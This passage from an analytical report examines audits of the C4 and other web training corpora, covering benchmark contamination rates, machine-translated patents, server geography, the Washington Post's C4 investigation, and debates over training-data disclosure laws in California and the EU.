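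Two pieces of evidence support this explanation, though neither is conclusive. First, Dodge and colleagues found the test files for WiC and other benchmarks on GitHub and searched the unfiltered Common Crawl text for phrases from them. They read the matching pages and found no copy of any of the tests, but this 2021 search used only selected phrases. Second, WiC's rates look unlike COPA's. They were 64% in C4, 60% in RedPajama, 49% in OSCAR and 19% in The Pile, whereas a complete copy of the file would have given 100%. However, C4's filters could have left only part of a file. Opening the matching pages in WIMBD's index would test the explanation directly by showing which websites they came from.

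Even if the matches came from dictionary pages, they could still reveal the answers to WiC items. Dictionaries usually group their examples by meaning, so two sentences under the same definition would show that the word means the same thing in both.

### What a match can and cannot show

Elazar and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on exact-match contamination. A document could match even if the parts of a test question are far apart in it or there by coincidence, so there may be fewer exact copies than matches. The rates don't include reworded questions, so total contamination could be higher than the bound.

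A match also doesn't show that any model's score was too high. The training text may have contained the question without the answer, the model may not have retained it, or it may have been able to solve the question anyway. Researchers could check by comparing a model's results on matched and unmatched questions of similar difficulty or, better, by training it again without the matched text. There is some evidence of inflated scores for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to. About 30% of its items were in C4, and Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work in which overlap with the training text raised models' results. For most of the other benchmarks, their search shows only that a model could have memorised the test.

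### Later searches

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched for questions from 24 current benchmarks in several corpora, including The Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and new Common Crawl snapshots. They split each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. This method can find a question with a small change in one place, which a search for the whole question would miss.

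In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, were dirty, as were 32.6% of those from the harder version of ARC, a set of school science questions. Newer and more difficult tests had lower rates. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline and 0.9% in a snapshot from January 2025, and Humanity's Last Exam had none in any corpus. For the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the rate in the January snapshot was 10%, but that is only three of 30 questions.

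The study's highest figure, 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD, needs the same caution as the 2021 figure for QNLI. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. The rate also depends heavily on the snapshot, rising from 2.7% in January 2025 to 33.0% in the next one.

Xu and colleagues also looked for answers, which WIMBD had not done. They had a language model sort the dirty items, and it found the question and correct answer together, in the benchmark's own format, for 82.6% of those in DCLM-baseline and 58% of those in the January snapshot. This makes memorisation a more serious possibility than question matches alone would. They think many published scores may be too high, but their evidence is about the corpora, and they did not compare models' scores with and without the dirty items.

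*SoftMatcha 2* gives an idea of how much exact matching misses. Its developers searched the web corpus FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. An exact search flagged 338 of them, and a search that also allowed similar words flagged 36 more. The developers read all 36 and confirmed 29, which adds about 9% to the exact search's total. Of those 29, 18 differed slightly in wording, often by only a comma, and the other 11 had different numbers. For example, one mathematics benchmark question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and a page in the corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

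It is debatable whether that last kind should count as contamination, because people also ordinarily learn mathematics by working through similar problems. The 9% probably underestimates how much exact matching misses, because SoftMatcha 2 compares texts word by word and would also miss a thorough paraphrase. It can't even match "U.S." with "United States".

Developers who find a match after training a model can leave the contaminated test out of its evaluation, as Elazar and colleagues advise. Those still building the corpus can remove the matching text, and Ai2 has since released a tool called decon for this. Removal depends on the same kind of search, so any paraphrase that the search misses stays in the corpus. Removal also can't protect a test that doesn't exist yet. Dodge and colleagues instead favoured having people regularly write new questions, which a crawler is less likely to have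 collected already.

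## Where the text came from, and the argument for disclosing it

Dodge and colleagues ranked the websites in C4 by the number of tokens they contributed. Google's patent search site, patents.google.com, came first. The top 25 also included a second patent site, Wikipedia, several newspapers, open-access science publishers and the document-sharing site Scribd.

Google translates foreign patents into English by machine, so the researchers looked there for text that no person had written. They counted patents by issuing office, and their counts total 90,671. Of these, 78% came from the United States and 10.6% from offices that require another language, such as those of Japan, China and South Korea. The researchers call just over 10% an upper bound, because applicants can sometimes file their own translations. But that figure leaves out the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property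 Organization, which accept several languages, even though the paper's own example of a scanned and translated German patent comes from the latter. Adding these two and the small offices grouped as "other" would raise the upper bound to about 19%.

Patents make up only 0.025% of C4's documents. The finding proves that C4 contains machine-translated text but doesn't show how much machine-written text there is on other sites. Elazar and colleagues put patents.google.com at less than 0.05% of C4, which is probably a share of pages. If it were a share of tokens, the patents would average at most about 850 tokens each, and patents are usually much longer.

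The 2021 paper's summary also mentions a significant amount of text from US military websites, but the count was only 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages, or about 0.02% of the corpus. British military sites added another 1.2 million tokens.

### Dates and countries

Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of the pages they sampled dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older ones. Some of the text may be newer than estimated, because they dated each page by when the Internet Archive first recorded it, and the owner may have rewritten it since.

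The geographical results were more lopsided. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the 175,000 sampled pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. India therefore accounted for about 1.7% of the whole sample, and Nigeria for roughly 27 pages.

Server location is a poor guide to where a writer lives. A Nigerian newspaper may rent space in an American data centre, and large websites keep copies in several countries and serve each visitor from a nearby one. Both practices probably inflate the American share, but the audit can't show by how much. The audit is good evidence that C4's pages sat mostly on American servers, but much weaker evidence that Nigerians wrote almost none of them. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on 100,000 addresses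 from each of five corpora and again found most pages hosted in the United States and much of the rest in other English-speaking countries. They also relied on server location, so their result is subject to the same bias.

"What's In My Big Data?" also counted C4's domains, which the 2021 paper had confused with its documents. C4 has 15.7 million domains, with an average of 23 pages each. Half of the domains contributed fewer than 965 tokens.

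### The Washington Post's investigation

These counts reached a much wider audience in April 2023, when the Washington Post published an investigation of C4 based on data from Ai2. Two of the journalists, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. Ai2 first sent them the 1,000 largest domains, which they planned to categorise by hand. Those held only 8% of the tokens, so Ai2 extracted all 15.7 million domains. The journalists merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site, and the analytics firm Similarweb helped them categorise about two thirds of the domains. Many of the others had gone offline.

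The Post ranked the sites by number of tokens. Friedman, in *AI models have more than likely been trained on your website*, reports that Google's patent search, Wikipedia and Scribd ranked highest. Friedman also noticed b-ok.org, a pirated-ebook site that the US Justice Department had seized the year before. Readers could type in any domain and see whether C4 contained it. Willison (2023), a programmer, found his blog in 106,649th place, with 189,767 tokens. Goodwin, in *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google's C4 dataset*, found his trade publication and a sister brand that no longer existed.

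Ai2 also let the journalists search the full text, where they got 200 million hits for the copyright symbol. If each hit is a page, that is more than half of C4. But the total would include text outside the finished corpus if the Post's searches also covered pages that C4's filters removed, as an unrestricted search of WIMBD's index does. That could explain the Post's hits for "swastika". In any case, the copyright symbol is a poor measure of copyrighted material, since most writing on the web is under copyright with or without it.

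The Post's headline referred to ChatGPT, but C4 is Google's corpus, and a site's presence in it doesn't show that OpenAI used the site. Goodwin noted that C4 was only part of what such models learned from. The Post could examine C4 because the files were public, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine ChatGPT's training data.

### From data to behaviour

Both research teams used their findings to argue for more disclosure. Their combined argument is that training data shapes what a model does, and people can't tell what a corpus contains just from knowing how developers made it. They can find out with inexpensive tools, so developers should document their data or release it.

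The claim about behaviour is true but vaguer than it sounds. Elazar and colleagues cite work that found a high correlation between how often a term occurs in a corpus and how well models reason with it. Experiments that train models on differently filtered text, like those of Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, show an effect more directly. But there is usually no rule for predicting a particular behaviour from a particular count. Dodge and colleagues, for example, had only a correlation for the sentiment gap between "Jewish" and "Arab".

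After pretraining, developers also train models to follow instructions and refuse some requests, which can change how a model handles a subject even if the corpus stays the same. *AB 2013* (2024), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, goes too far in saying that the usefulness and fairness of an AI's outputs depend "entirely" on its training data. Auditing the data can't replace testing the model, but it can suggest which tests to run. For instance, African American English is scarce in C4, which is a good reason to check how well a model trained on C4 understands the dialect.

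### Recipes, contents and cost

The evidence that knowing how a corpus was built doesn't reveal what it contains is much stronger. Google's engineers openly described the blocklist, but nobody could have worked out from their description which dialects it would affect most. Elazar and colleagues also found that only 0.04% of the documents in mC4-en were identical to documents in C4, even though mC4-en was built from more of Common Crawl, including the snapshot behind C4. If mC4-en contained all of C4, the figure would be about 9%. The overlap is probably so small because the two corpora format the same pages differently.

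Cost is hardly an obstacle for a large developer. Counting C4's tokens by domain took three and a half hours and cost about $33, out of $443 for all of WIMBD's analyses of C4. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, the domain count for a corpus of ten trillion tokens would cost about $2,200, and all the analyses together about $29,000.

The tools need the files, and sometimes the files lack the necessary information. C4 records the address of every page, but The Pile and OpenWebText don't, so nobody can count their domains from the released data alone. Developers have to record the addresses when they collect the text.

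All this is a stronger argument for documenting training data than for releasing it. A developer could run WIMBD in private and publish the counts, and the public would learn a good deal without seeing the text. But releasing the text lets outsiders check the counts and ask questions the developer didn't think of or would rather avoid. For example, readers can spot the errors in WIMBD's own table of personal data only because the paper also gives the raw counts.

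### Legal risk, trade secrets and privacy

Ai2 lets researchers apply for access to its search indexes of C4, OpenWebText, RedPajama and its own corpus, Dolma. It doesn't offer access to its indexes of The Pile and LAION because of "some legal issues" that it doesn't specify. By October 2023, The Pile was no longer available for public download. WIMBD's statistics on The Pile and LAION are still public, so Ai2 was able to document both corpora despite the legal issues that kept it from opening the indexes.

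Companies have reason to worry too. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits over books allegedly pirated to train xAI's model Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. A detailed list of sources would help such plaintiffs, which explains why developers keep quiet. But that is a weak reason for the public to accept their silence, because copyright holders can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. Unfortunately, the risk is greatest for open projects, because anyone can search their data for evidence.

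The objection about trade secrets is stronger. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that choosing the data for a model takes expertise and that the selection is valuable (San Jose Inside, *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*). xAI made a similar argument when it sued California over the state's disclosure law, AB 2013, saying that its datasets are valuable because they are not public (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A competitor could use a ranked list of domains to decide where to look for text. But a competitor would seem to gain little from most of WIMBD's sixteen analyses, which produce figures such as the number of phone numbers in a corpus or the share of a benchmark's questions found there.

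In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, and that xAI hasn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the state, argues that users need this information to make informed choices.

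Privacy is mainly an objection to releasing the corpus itself. Anyone who publishes C4 also republishes millions of phone numbers, including some that their owners may since have taken off the web, and a search index makes them easier to find. Publishing only a count of the phone numbers doesn't expose them. Keeping a corpus secret doesn't fully protect people either, since a model can repeat personal data from a corpus that nobody outside the company has seen.

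Some demands for disclosure are also impractical. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data, on the grounds that the information often doesn't exist. C4's records, for example, have no field for an author or copyright owner. They do include web addresses, so developers could list the source sites instead.

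### Ai2's own corpora

Ai2 has followed its own advice with the models it trains. While building Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, Ai2's researchers used WIMBD's lists of the most common n-grams to find junk that their filters had missed. Ai2 published the corpus and in 2024 released its first OLMo models, trained on Dolma. It has continued to publish its data with later models. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, it published Dolma 3, a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens, and the smaller mixture drawn from it for pretraining.

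In April 2025 Ai2 also introduced OLMoTrace. Unlike WIMBD, which counts what is in a corpus, OLMoTrace starts with a model's answer. It looks for long passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and within seconds it displays the documents that contain them. Ai2 has made it available for Olmo 3 as well.

OLMoTrace only partly connects a model's behaviour to its training data. If a model gives a false date, a user may find a web page in the training data with the same mistake. But the model might have given that date without the page, and Ai2's researchers warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The program also finds no match when a model rephrases what it has learned.

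### What the law requires and what developers publish

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. The law sets no penalties of its own, but in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) expect that the state will be able to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

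The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary from providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025, and the requirement has applied to new models since August of that year. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The template requires more detail about websites than California's law does, partly because the summaries are meant to help copyright holders. Providers must list the largest 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list.

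| What the audits measured | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from each website | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of the largest 10% of scraped domains |
| Total size | Number of data points, which may be a range | A broad size band |
| Age of the pages | Dates of collection and first use | Period of collection |
| Number of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses | Whether the data includes personal information | No count |
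| Pages removed by a filter, by topic and dialect | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Measures for removing illegal content |
| Benchmark questions and duplicates | No count | No count |

The overlap is not evidence that the audits influenced either set of rules. Other researchers had been calling for better dataset documentation since at least 2018, and legislators had their own reasons to act, such as copyright and consumer protection.

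C4 shows how much an accurate summary can leave out. Under AB 2013, a developer could describe it as 365 million English web pages from Common Crawl, collected in April 2019, with some personal and copyrighted material, and cleaned to remove offensive language and repeated text. Readers would not learn about the patents, the pirated ebooks, or the disproportionate removal of pages labelled African American English.

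The EU's template would reveal more about C4's sources. Its list of the largest 10% of domains would have almost 1.6 million entries, with patents.google.com at or near the top. The list would cover roughly 80% of the tokens if domain sizes follow a lognormal curve (their logarithms form a bell curve), which fits WIMBD's figures fairly well. The template would still reveal nothing about the blocklist's effects, because it doesn't require a description of who wrote the removed text or what it was about.

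Leading developers publish far less than the audits did. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the makers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had said little about the sources, size or contents of their data. OpenAI's summary for California now groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad groups. Popular AI points out that an illustrator could learn a source and a range of dates from such a summary, but not whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing. In 2023, anyone with a website could use the Post's tool to see how many tokens the site had contributed to C4.
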